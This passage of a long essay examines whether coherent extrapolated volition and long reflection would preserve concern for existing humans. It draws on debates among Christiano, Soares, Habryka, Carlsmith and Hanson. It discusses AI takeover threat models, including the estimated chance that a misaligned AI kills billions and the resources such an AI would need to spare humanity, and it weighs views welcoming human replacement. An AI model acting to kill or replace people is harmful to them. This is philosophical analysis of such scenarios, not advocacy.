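He also decided against giving each individual's volition a separate say, which could have let people veto their own deaths. He reasoned that humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, so any error in the rules for individuals would be permanent. He also worried that an AI following only a six-month-old's volition might turn the baby into something other than a human adult, because the baby has no wish to become one.

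CEV does not guarantee that existing humans survive, but their survival is the most likely result if the procedure works as Yudkowsky intends. Even people who came to prefer a galaxy full of digital minds would have little reason to leave out the eight billion humans already here, since keeping them as uploads would take few resources and still leave room for the new minds. People who want to stay on Earth in their own bodies are less secure, because keeping them would take far more resources.

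### Why only living humans count

CEV gives possible successors no votes, and they matter only as much as living humans come to care about them. If they had votes, they would outnumber humans and win almost any contest. Excluding them may protect existing people more than any of the explicit safeguards do, unless the voters decide to add up everybody's welfare impartially.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives his reasons for including only humans. Animals might have volitions we would regret including, such as a wish to become god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals. If animals do matter, humans who think about it long enough will want to protect them, and the AI will do so on the humans' behalf. If animals don't matter in that way, giving them votes from the start would be a mistake that is hard to undo. He makes similar points about intelligent aliens, whose values might be as strange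 to us as a parasitic wasp's.

These arguments would also justify excluding everyone on Earth except the programmers, as he points out. The programmers could say that other people might have horrible volitions, and that if those people ought to have votes, the programmers' own volition would give votes to them. He therefore relies mainly on fairness and politics. A project's members would be behaving like "jerks" if they took account only of themselves, and they would give everyone else a reason to fight over the AI. Including all living humans is also a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The dead can't withdraw their political support (the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us"), and neither can animals.

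Taken alone, this is more of a peace treaty than an expression of concern. But it doesn't explain why he includes babies, uncontacted tribes and people in cryonic storage, who have no more political power than Szilard. Yudkowsky says that it would be worse to ignore powerless people who are alive than powerless people who are dead, and that their relatives might be offended. He adds that they will be present in the future. In giving that last reason, he assumes that they will survive, but CEV could in principle decide against that.

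Yudkowsky writes more warmly in the 2004 document, saying that he values his "friends and fellows", the six billion people then alive, along with their lives and liberties. He adds that the octillions who might live later could seem far weightier, "but we six billion carry the seed complexity". The first remark treats living people as objects of concern, and the second treats them as the source of the goal. Only the second is needed to justify starting from their minds, and a complete recording of those minds would be enough for that.

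A commenter on Arbital doubted that living humans are an especially natural group. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist could include all humans who have ever lived, and a parent of many children could include future generations. The commenter argued that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it would make more sense to give each person enough influence that they had no reason to sabotage the project. Equal votes take much power from investors, researchers and regulators, who are well placed to sabotage the project.

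The choice between these groups could affect whether the living survive. The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, and their own survival isn't at stake. Future generations might favour whichever plan brought them into existence. An AI that weighted people by influence might give the owners of digital minds more say than everyone those minds could replace. Yudkowsky's reasons for starting with living humans are largely practical, but existing people are therefore much better off with his starting point than with most of the alternatives.

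### Many ways to become wiser

CEV assumes that there is an answer to what Anna would want if she knew more and thought longer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is always a single answer. Human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and different ways of untangling them may produce different values. If Anna instead had a utility function written down in her head, an AI could improve her knowledge without changing her values.

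Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world of tiny flowing mirrors that compute something humans have no concept of, a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. The original Joe would rather have a world of puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe considers a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious or may have gone wrong, and Carlsmith is not sure there is a fact about which.

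The order of experiences could also matter. Suppose one model of Anna spends fifty years with human grandchildren and then fifty with digital friends, while another has the same experiences in reverse order. Both end up equally well informed, and neither has made an error that the other could point out, but the first might refuse to exchange people for digital minds while the second might welcome it.

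An AI would need some way to choose between such procedures. Requiring full information wouldn't settle the choice, because both Annas have it. The AI could use whichever procedure Anna favours now, but she may have no settled opinion, or a foolish one. It could use the procedure she would favour after proper reflection, but then it would already have to know what proper reflection is. The resulting Anna's approval of how she got there isn't enough either, because if someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would be glad of the brainwashing.

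Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. The AI is supposed to work out a range of possible volitions and leave options open where they diverge. If half the possible Annas want successors and half don't, it should not replace anybody on her account. The lack of a single answer would then protect existing people. But if the programmers picked one order of experiences without realising that the order mattered, they would see no divergence, and their choice could decide whether humans survived. Yudkowsky grants that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results, but he doesn't much mind, as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live".

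Carlsmith allows that Anna's possible selves might still agree on a lot. Hardly any of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, and surely hardly any would want to kill eight billion people for no reason. It is less clear that they would agree about giving up those people for better successors, since Shiller and Panickssery have already thought carefully about this and reached opposite answers, and more thought might only make each of them surer.

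Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has automatic authority over the actual one. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. If Panickssery learned that a wiser version of herself would give up her family for better successors, she could likewise decline to follow its advice.

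CEV allows for such a refusal. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people only in ways they would wish, so it should leave out any change Panickssery would not want. But the AI still has to decide whether to consult her present self or her wiser, extrapolated self. Her present self might rule out a change because she hadn't understood it, while her wiser self has already stopped minding about her family.

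## The 2023 dispute over whether reflection keeps concern for existing creatures

In 2023, Oliver Habryka said that he would probably stop giving special weight to people now alive if he thought about it for long enough. He was commenting on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the LessWrong post that contains Soares's parable of the puppet shows. Like Yudkowsky in *Value is Fragile*, Soares had argued that an AI won't automatically welcome strange and diverse minds as humans do. Paul Christiano accepted this, but objected to what he thought Soares and Yudkowsky kept implying, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

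### Cows and fish

Christiano starts from how humans treat creatures too weak to bargain with them. People care a little about whether existing cows get what they want. This differs from enjoying the sight of cows, since someone who cared only about that could replace the herd with better cow-shaped objects. Humans do kill cows, but only when it gets them something they want. Christiano is confident that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. He calls this concern "kindness", for want of a better word.

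Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to examine, and they have some of this kindness. Christiano therefore found it strange that Soares and Yudkowsky, as he understood them, were 90% sure an AI would have less than a trillionth. He added that messy preferences give kindness more chances to appear. If an AI had a trillion unrelated preferences, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. Real preferences are not independent like this. Despite his argument, Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

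Soares replied that humans don't have this trait either, even at one part in a million. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that led the fish to rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. He thinks humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it friendship rather than simply grant its wishes.

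Soares's argument shows how a small amount of concern for what existing creatures want can have no effect. Suppose he values fish living as they now wish at 10 and fish that have learned friendship at 12, and each option costs $5. He will spend all his money on friendship. A bigger budget doesn't help the fish that want to stay as they are, because he would still get more value by spending the extra money on friendship. He isn't exactly replacing the fish, since the same fish may live through the change, but he hasn't asked them whether they want it.

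Christiano answered that ordinary people would ask the creatures what they wanted. If the creatures hated the proposed help, most people would try a different kind, and they wouldn't go ahead with something the creatures thought as bad as murder. He suspects that some utilitarians might, but regards them as unusual. The fish example makes Soares's position look better than it otherwise would, because fish can't say what they think of friendship, whereas humans can say clearly that they don't want to be killed or remade.

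Soares shifted his position slightly. He now thought there might be at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI with unplanned goals would keep existing humans around, though he expected it to warp them in some direction of its own.

### Minds that happened to be alive

Habryka doubted that the idea of kindness could withstand extreme optimisation. Under some versions of kindness, nearly all consideration goes to minds that could exist, and he thought it more likely than not that he would end up with one of these after thinking harder. He would then have no special interest in systems that "happened to have been alive in 2022" when he could extend his consideration to others that seemed better to him.

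Christiano pointed out that this was now an empirical claim about what humans would want after long reflection, and no longer an argument about AI. He didn't believe that humans would collectively discard 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. He also thought that an ordinary person who heard the claim put this way would doubt it, and would doubt that people who worry about AI have any expertise in human nature.

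If Habryka is right that most people would, on reflection, want their resources to go to better minds, a perfectly aligned AI could be as dangerous to existing humans as a misaligned one. An AI that carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition could kill everyone without having made a mistake about human values, so making the extrapolation more accurate would not prevent this.

However, Habryka's claims vary in strength. At first he predicts where he will probably end up. Later he says this is only one possible endpoint, and that the concept could break down in thousands or perhaps millions of ways. Later still he says extrapolated humans would give almost no value to respecting the preferences of existing weak agents. The second claim makes the third harder to support, because someone who can't predict where reflection leads can't be very sure that it leads away from concern for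 existing people. Habryka could reply that the exact preference Christiano describes is only a small share of the possible outcomes, so a chaotic process probably won't produce it. But humans would already care about the people around them when they began reflecting, which should make endpoints close to that concern more likely than they would be in a random draw.

The target may also be larger than Habryka suggests, because a very powerful civilisation could keep people alive with a tiny share of its resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that an AI could preserve the Earth with less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, or keep everyone as uploads with perhaps a trillionth. Most of the loss would come from delaying industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. If humans now give existing creatures a millionth of their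 resources and reflection removed 99% of that, they would still give one part in a hundred million, at least ten times the share needed to preserve the Earth.

That calculation assumes that the remaining concern is still for the creatures themselves. A reader of the Redwood notes, discussing aliens who might pay an AI to spare us, thought the aliens would do so only if the loss of humans saddened them in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. If reflection shifted people's kindness from existing creatures to good lives in general, people could become much kinder overall without keeping any existing creature alive.

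### Sky gods and existing people

Christiano described Habryka's view as a kind of impartiality between creatures that exist and creatures that might exist, which Habryka thought missed his point. He compared himself to someone in a premodern society whose neighbour is shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those future people have kept their values and haven't become harsh, but they have learned that "gods" was a poor concept for what they cared about. Habryka expected "existing", "preference" and perhaps even "agent" to turn out to be confused in a similar way.

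People stopped feeding the neighbour's gods because they found out that the gods didn't exist, but no discovery will show that the people of 2022 didn't exist, which weakens the comparison. Habryka needs the more modest claim that the concept of an existing person will become unclear when people can copy themselves and edit their memories. It probably will in some cases, since nobody knows quite what concern for Anna requires once there are forty slightly different Annas. But these cases don't cast doubt on clear ones, such as an AI killing eight billion people who have asked it not to.

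So reflection could remove concern for existing people in two ways. It could show that the concern depends on a factual mistake, as the worship of gods did, or it could persuade people, without correcting any factual belief, that a date of birth is a bad reason to favour anyone. Cohen's followers face the second argument as a charge of status quo bias. People rarely care about an existing creature because of a date, but Habryka's phrase about being alive in 2022 makes the charge sound plausible because a date is obviously arbitrary.

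Another commenter replied to Habryka that the relevant kindness is towards things that already exist, *because* they already exist, and that filling part of the universe with new objects of kindness is something else. If that accurately describes what people value, then existence is part of the value, and removing it changes the value instead of correcting it. People still might not keep the value, because they could understand it perfectly and decide that they didn't like it.

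Redwood Research unintentionally gives Habryka some support. It considers whether an AI might acquire a harmful fixation on existing humans because humans feature so heavily in its training, and thinks this fairly unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected would probably come to endorse something less specific than caring about the state of the people now alive. A benevolent fixation on those people would be just as specific, so if reflection tends to generalise an AI's attitudes, it makes both cruelty and kindness towards us in particular less likely.

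Commenters on the 2023 post who examined their own values reached different answers. One thought that, after reflection, he might want his own copies to "wink out" so that better things could have the resources. He would accept this because his present self already does. But he expected to still want to keep humans alive if they preferred not to cease to exist, and he thought most other people would too. Another loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of his money to end it, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. His view is easy to reconcile with concern for existing creatures, since such a future doesn't require killing any chickens.

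### Leaving creatures alone or acting for them

Christiano and Soares also disagree about what respecting a preference means. For Christiano, it involves autonomy, self-determination and what the creatures themselves say about their treatment. Soares thinks this leaves too many questions unanswered. A powerful being that satisfied a teenager's preferences might let him permanently commit to a foolish philosophy. It would also have to decide whether a baby it met should grow up.

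*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the point. It describes a hypothetical AI that spends a tiny part of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The page offers several of the phrase's many possible readings as illustrations, without predicting any of them.

| What the AI does | How it could turn out |
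|---|---|
| Grants any wish that fits the budget | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Separates people first, then grants their wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives |
| Satisfies every apparent preference in a small world | Spite and vengeance come true along with love |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s forever | People outgrow the rules but can't change them |
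| Lets people change but nudges them | They slowly become what the AI prefers |
| Uploads everyone and leaves them alone | The first to master the system rules it permanently |

In most of these rows, the AI does something for people without anyone checking whether they would accept the outcome. Asking them, as Christiano suggests, would catch some of the failures. It might not catch the nudging, because Soares worries that people with inconsistent preferences could approve of each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. As the last row shows, leaving people alone isn't safe either, and a baby would die without care.

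One commenter on the 2023 post proposed starting with non-intervention as a first approximation, then working out which outside influences suit a particular creature. Such a helper would offer acceptable options without manipulating the choice. It would leave some value unrealised because people often choose badly, whereas an optimiser tries to realise all of it. Another commenter observed that a nice person isn't trying to be maximally nice. Both comments describe how decent people treat their neighbours better than any instruction to maximise the satisfaction of the neighbours' preferences.

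Soares and Yudkowsky think human concern for nature supports the other side. They say humans like to preserve the environment, but a mature humanity would probably edit it, for instance by removing mosquitoes that kill children or giving anaesthetic to creatures that larvae eat alive. Similarly, they argue, an AI that liked to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. But these edits to nature would stop one creature from harming another. People can approve of that and still think it wrong to alter a harmless creature to make it more appealing to themselves.

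Horses are a more awkward example for Christiano. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that horses survived the loss of most of their economic use because some humans like having them around. An AI would likewise spare humans if it liked having them around more than whatever else it could build from their bodies. But people who enjoy horses mostly breed, train and ride them, without trying to find out what the horses would choose. This looks more like liking a kind of animal than caring what each animal wants.

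### Steering one's own reflection

Someone who now cares about existing people has a reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't. One participant in the debate argued that an agent would not go through with a process of reflection if it could foresee that the process would horrify it. An AI that started with any kindness would therefore steer its own development so that it ended up recognisably kind. The same ought to be true of humans. If people could see that ten thousand years of thought would lead them to give up their families, they could think about something else, or keep thinking but rule out that conclusion in advance.

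Habryka replied that he didn't expect his own reflection to feel horrifying from the inside. Many effective altruists have reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, which he finds deeply horrifying, but they evidently didn't find it so, or they would have stopped. People judge their own reasoning by the values they hold at the time, including their views about what makes a good argument. Someone who loves her neighbours but also hates being biased may follow an argument against partiality and approve of each step she takes.

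Small steps are a particular danger. Suppose humanity begins by reserving a thousandth of its resources for existing people, and each round of reflection reduces that share by 1%, too little for anyone to object to. After 1,000 rounds the share is about four parts in a hundred million, still more than Redwood Research's billionth for preserving the Earth. After 1,400 rounds it is less than a billionth. An agent that compared each round only with the one before would never be alarmed, but if it compared each round with the beginning, it would notice the decline early and could set a minimum.

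People could also set the minimum before they start reflecting. A commenter predicted that many humans would make trades and binding commitments beforehand, so preferences that wouldn't survive reflection might still strongly influence the future. He thought such commitments were probably unwise. They would be if the conclusion people were guarding against was correct, but if there is no fact about which endpoint of reflection is correct, it is hard to see what is wrong with a population protecting its own members first.

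The steering argument is more reassuring about humans than about AIs. Humans already care about one another, so they have that concern to preserve. An AI would need to care about humans in roughly the right way before it began to reflect; otherwise it would steer carefully towards something else.

### Neighbours who collect paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that human values include rules for living among agents who want different things. He observes that Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, has a lot in common with a total utilitarian, since both want to fill the universe with one ideal pattern. Replacing paperclips with pleasure or Yudkowsky's "Fun" makes the pattern better but doesn't save the creatures that already exist.

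Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. He takes an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to extremely slow aliens. The aliens had something like factory farming, and Fridman could escape and remake their world. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman was presumably nice and wouldn't slaughter all the aliens on his way out. Their wish to live counts against killing them, even though they want a very different world from the one he wants.

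Carlsmith's idea of niceness relies more on respecting boundaries than on adopting other people's preferences. He doesn't think a nice agent must adopt everyone's preferences, since that would include those of sadists. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack them in their garages. A utilitarian might regret the waste and wonder how to put the garages to better use, while a liberal thinks the collectors should be free to do what they like there as long as they don't hurt anyone. Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do within their own sphere "meddling preferences", and most theories of what makes a world good include many of them.

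Carlsmith's view gives Christiano a better answer to the fish example than the one Christiano gave. Soares asks which state of the fish is best and spends his $5 accordingly. On Carlsmith's view, if the fish are agents with lives of their own, Soares isn't entitled to remake them for a slightly better result. Carlsmith allows people to cross a boundary to stop abuse or genocide, usually because someone inside is already violating another boundary. That exception would allow intervening against the mosquitoes that kill children, but it wouldn't allow an AI to interfere with humans because it found them unpalatable.

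Boundaries also make the preference for existing creatures look less arbitrary. A person who doesn't exist has no body to invade and no house to break into. Someone who respects boundaries will therefore treat existing people differently from possible ones without having to claim that existing people are worth more. Only the eight billion could object before they were killed and replaced by a trillion happier successors.

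But Carlsmith doesn't show that the norms would survive reflection. He calls them unsettled, doesn't expect many kinds of agent to converge on them, and says only that he hopes vastly enhanced humans would not kill everyone. The norms also have practical benefits that may explain why people adopted them. Secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go into conflict, and tolerant countries attract talented immigrants. A being that nobody could resist or leave would gain little from either. Still, humans may have come to value restraint for its own sake, as Yudkowsky thinks they came to value novelty, and could then keep it after it stopped being useful.

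Reciprocity might still protect existing creatures if reflection removed people's special concern for them. Christiano finds it hard to separate human kindness from the thought that the positions could have been reversed. Carlsmith similarly wants humans to be agents whom aliens would not fear if they learned they were about to create us. A person who had lost all special feeling for existing creatures could still follow a rule of treating others as she would want to be treated in their place, if only because she would want her own creations to follow it.

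None of this favours humans as such. Carlsmith thinks that if intelligent AIs with moral standing already shared the world with us, whoever extrapolated humanity's volition should plausibly include the AIs' volition too. The norms would protect existing people's lives and homes but wouldn't entitle them to the galaxies. He thinks turning nearly all the galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, even if everyone's rights were secure, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

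### What people say when asked

Christiano's appeal to ordinary people can be partly tested, but the available studies are about related questions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments in which 5,776 participants judged populations by how many happy and unhappy people they contained. Participants thought it good to create new happy people, and they preferred populations with higher total welfare and those with higher average welfare. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, the preference for higher total welfare became stronger.

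That slightly supports Habryka, since people who add up welfare impartially have less reason to keep the particular people who exist. But the participants were comparing states of the world, which Caviola and colleagues distinguish from judging which actions are permissible. Participants also judged it preferable to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, which suggests that their answers are a poor guide to what they would think after a week of reflection, and a worse one to what they would think after a thousand years.

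*Switching Away from Utilitarianism* comes closer to testing an exchange of lives. The study gave 100 online participants one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley onto a side track. Diverting it was acceptable to 72% of participants when this would kill one person and save five, but to only 28% when it would kill one and save one. Most people evidently don't regard lives as interchangeable in the way that Singer's receptacles are. But the trolley case involves two existing people, not a person and a possible successor, and the study suggests that participants may just dislike interfering with the status quo for no benefit. Habryka expects reflection to remove that kind of reluctance, so the result can't show that he is wrong.

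Attitudes to AI are even less informative. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports nationally representative surveys of American adults. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, but 38% supported legal rights for it. People might want a ban because they fear replacement, or because they don't want anyone to create minds that could suffer. Support for a ban or for legal rights also doesn't show what people would give up for happier successors.

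People who work on AI have probably thought about AI replacing humans more than most. The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior and to make the universe better. He estimates that about 5% think humans should give way because AI will be fitter to survive. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay that warns against utilitarians at AI companies, cites both figures. Neither figure comes from a survey. Even if both are right, they don't show that reflection produced these views, because people who already found the idea of replacement attractive may have been more likely to enter the field.

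A more direct study would ask people whether they would replace everyone alive with happier beings, asking separately about painless killing and a gradual end to births. Participants would then debate the question for several days and answer again. If most became more willing, Christiano would have to explain why further thought should reverse the trend. If most became less willing, Habryka could still say that a few days is far less reflection than he has in mind.

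## Human descendants whose values change, and AIs whose values differ

Christiano and Habryka debated what people would value after long reflection, but values mostly change without it. Children grow up in a different economy from their parents and come to want different things. Suppose this continues until our distant descendants run a world that we would find worthless, however long we thought about it. In a second future, AIs run exactly the same world. Most people dread the second future and hardly think about the first. The economist Robin Hanson says they have no good reason to treat the two differently.

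### Hanson's charge

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson (2023) assumes that human culture is very plastic, that it has changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and that the pace of change will probably rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's pace, someone who lived to eighty would see as much change as 4,000 years would now bring. In old age she would share the world with people at least as foreign to her as the ancient Egyptians are to us, and they would have more power than she did.

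He had made a similar point in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned of machines far more capable than people. He saw their fear as one case of a more general conflict, in which older people dislike the values of younger, more powerful generations whose lives overlap with theirs.

In the usual AI story, a single system rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. Hanson lists three differences between this and ordinary change. First, the descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, though he doubts this matters much. Second, the change happens faster, though he finds such speed implausible. Third, a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it has overtaken.

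Hanson recorded more than a dozen conversations about AI risk and concluded, in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, that how partial people feel towards humans best explains their disagreements about it. People who feel more partial also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and more like one another, and he takes this clustering as evidence that partiality causes these views. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the partiality partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. But the views would also cluster if people started from a factual belief. Someone who has concluded that AIs will have alien goals has reason both to expect deception and to side with humans.

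Hanson (2025) repeated the charge in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on the day Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. He reads them as arguing that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. He replies that this argument proves far too much. Culture and natural selection shape our descendants as training shapes AIs, so by the same argument any large group of changed descendants would kill whoever was weaker.

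That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks we can learn nothing from training, but some minds are more predictable than others. Nobody knows what a newborn will want at forty, though we can be fairly sure they won't want to turn the oceans into paperclips.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith takes seriously the charge that fear of difference is prejudice, but denies that it always is. It isn't prejudice, for example, to fear a neighbour who likes murdering people. He separates Hanson's claim that AIs will be more like us than people fear from his claim that future humans will be less like us than people hope. He thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for the first. He finds the second uncomfortable, but it is not a reason to worry less about AI. If our descendants were going to build a worthless world, anyone who cared about the future would have to worry about them as well.

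### An even deeper atheism

Carlsmith takes the comparison much further in *An even deeper atheism*. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence, and he finds this mistrust in Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky still trusts human hearts, and Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's arguments justify that trust.

The argument for fragility relies on extremal Goodhart, the tendency of similar measures to diverge under extreme optimisation. As usually stated, the argument sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be and still matter. It implies that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, and apparently that a person with slightly wrong values would too.

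Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco area's railway, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to the poor and not stealing from them, but diverge when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism would then mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would mean everyone singing to God inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

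Even people who share a moral theory might come to disagree about what is valuable. Classical utilitarians all want as much pleasure as possible, but on reflection they could split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. One group would fill the universe with hedonium-1 and another with hedonium-2. If a small change to the definition of happiness destroys its value, each group should regard the other as little better than a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith credits the example to Carl Shulman.

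People whose values have diverged may not come to agree by reflecting more. Yudkowsky holds that reality corrects false beliefs but nothing similar corrects goals, so an AI that tidies up its tangled motives could end up wanting almost anything. Carlsmith replies that humans also have tangled motives and try to tidy them up. Much of what people want is also for themselves and their families. Two people whose minds work in exactly the same way can still be at odds, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

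If small differences in values are fatal, the argument also applies to the person making it. She might read a book or fall in love, and her values would be slightly different from then on, so she can't trust her later self with the future either. She would have to become dictator of the universe immediately, and even that would be too late, because her values would already have changed by the time she decided to do it.

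Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, and he says it isn't Yudkowsky's view either. He is showing where certain assumptions lead when followed all the way, and he thinks most of them are questionable. He expects that very many humans, given total power, would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live.

Much depends on how quickly a future loses value by your standards as the values of whoever optimises it diverge from yours. Suppose, for illustration, a friend's values are at distance 1 from yours, a remote descendant's at distance 30 and an AI's at distance 100. Suppose also that a future optimised by someone at distance *d* keeps a fraction e^(−kd) of its value by your standards, where a larger *k* means that value is more fragile.

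| k | Friend | Remote descendant | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.005% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Someone can trust their friends and still regard AI as a catastrophe for value only in the middle row, where the descendants also lose 95% of the value. Someone who trusts the descendants as well must believe that their values will stay much closer to ours, which Hanson denies.

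A reader of the essay objected that the deeper atheism would make ordinary population growth a disaster, since every newcomer has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. But probably no one would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with eight billion. Part of the reason is that no newcomer gets to optimise the universe. Carlsmith draws a similar lesson about AI. People have never all wanted the same things, and they can live together partly because none of them has unlimited power. He adds that dividing power among many AIs would not be enough, because they might still keep one another in check after all the humans were dead.

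### Rome's values, fixed for ever

Soares (2022) welcomes changes in values. He thinks a small group may one day have to use powerful AI to stop anyone from destroying the world with it, and in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* he asks how the group could do this without also deciding what the future will be like. He doesn't want the group to make its own moral opinions permanent, or even those of all humanity today. If the Romans had made theirs permanent two thousand years ago, moral progress would have stopped then, and he thinks stopping it now would be just as tragic.

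In the same month, Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote that they hoped our children's values would astonish us, as children's values always have. So Hanson is wrong if he thinks Soares objects to any change in our descendants' values. But Soares needs a way to tell progress from drift.

We are glad the Romans failed to make us more Roman, but that doesn't show that their failure was good. As Carlsmith says of the ancient Greeks, nearly everyone is glad that history produced people with their own values. If we accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks it is better to ask whether the ancients themselves would, on reflection, be glad of how values changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have convinced him that nobody is by nature another person's property, then preventing its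 abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily say this, because he thinks reason has only modestly influenced how values change. And if Aristotle would still have been horrified after hearing every argument, his example gives us no reason to welcome descendants who would horrify us in the same way.

One commenter told Soares that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral, so whoever picks one influences the result. A defender of the essay replied that the aim is only to avoid favouring the values of whoever runs the AI. He expected people to converge on whether to enslave anyone, but not on whether vanilla is better than chocolate. The commenter is right about neutrality, and *What is value lock-in?* acknowledges that keeping values open paradoxically means locking in a few, such as reason and empathy. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill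 on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill would have humanity debate for many centuries before doing anything irreversible.

The Roman argument does not require moral progress to come from humans. An AI could keep improving its morals, and a dictatorship could freeze its own even if it were human. The moral progress made since Rome also did not depend on anyone killing the Romans.

### Inherited standards

Children inherit ways of criticising values as well as the values themselves. They learn to ask how they would feel if someone treated them the way they treat others, and to be embarrassed by hypocrisy. If our descendants use these standards to revise their values, we might have made many of the same revisions, given time. An AI, however, might use consistency as its only standard for revising its values.

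This is a good reason to prefer the human future if the descendants do change in this way. Hanson thinks they mostly won't, because he expects competition, technology and chance to remain the main causes of changes in values. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be by us on reflection. Neither has much evidence, since nobody can observe what ancient people would conclude after centuries of thought.

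Judging successors by whether they inherit our standards does not favour humans as such. Over ten thousand years, our descendants could lose the habit of asking whether they are wrong. If they did, an AI that had learned to argue as we do, and that changed its mind for the same kinds of reasons, would be the better heir to those standards.

### Similar minds

Perhaps human values can't drift very far because human brains and bodies change so slowly. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange in which Katja Grace suggests that a core of values, such as experiencing happiness, has stayed much the same. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. That is weak evidence of a deep difference, because people who praised honour above happiness presumably still hated toothache and loved their children. But genetic engineering might eventually change even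 these feelings.

Soares and Bensinger's 2022 estimates rely heavily on similarity. They compared how the reachable universe would turn out if humans, aliens or AIs shaped it, and described their numbers as rough and unstable guesses not based on a model. They expected the best results from humans helped by a friendly superintelligence, followed by humans without one, then a randomly chosen alien species, and last an AI whose makers had failed to give it good values. They guessed that the value falls by a large factor at each step.

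They gave odds for a future in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. Converted to percentages, their odds give about a 14% chance of realising at least 95% of the future's potential value, and a further 68% chance of falling short of that but still doing at least as well as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations. They were much more pessimistic about AI. They thought it about 90% likely that, if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

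Aliens rank above AIs in this ranking because they would have evolved through processes more like those that shaped us, so they would be more likely to care about some of the same things. This makes a similar history valuable even in creatures with no human ancestors. Soares and Bensinger think that in the long run we should greatly improve our brains, or even replace ourselves with an entirely new sort of mind, and they want human values to guide that choice.

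Hanson expects early AIs to resemble us for a different reason. He thinks developers will build them to fill jobs that people used to do. Carlsmith thinks he moves too quickly from fitting into the economy to sharing our values. An AI could fit in without sharing our values, as a swindler can at a bank. One reader of Hanson's post suggested that the people who worry about AI mostly expect it to have no values at all, like a self-copying machine.

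Judging beings by their similarity to us doesn't favour humans just for being human, whoever is right about the AIs that people will actually build. A well-designed AI could think more like us than a descendant whose parents and grandparents had all edited their children's brains.

### Kinship

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson calls AIs our artificial descendants and says we must free them to choose what they will become. He expects them to inherit many legacies from us, and to differ from alien-built AIs about as much as we differ from those aliens' ancestors. If descent is what matters, he can say that AIs also descend from us.

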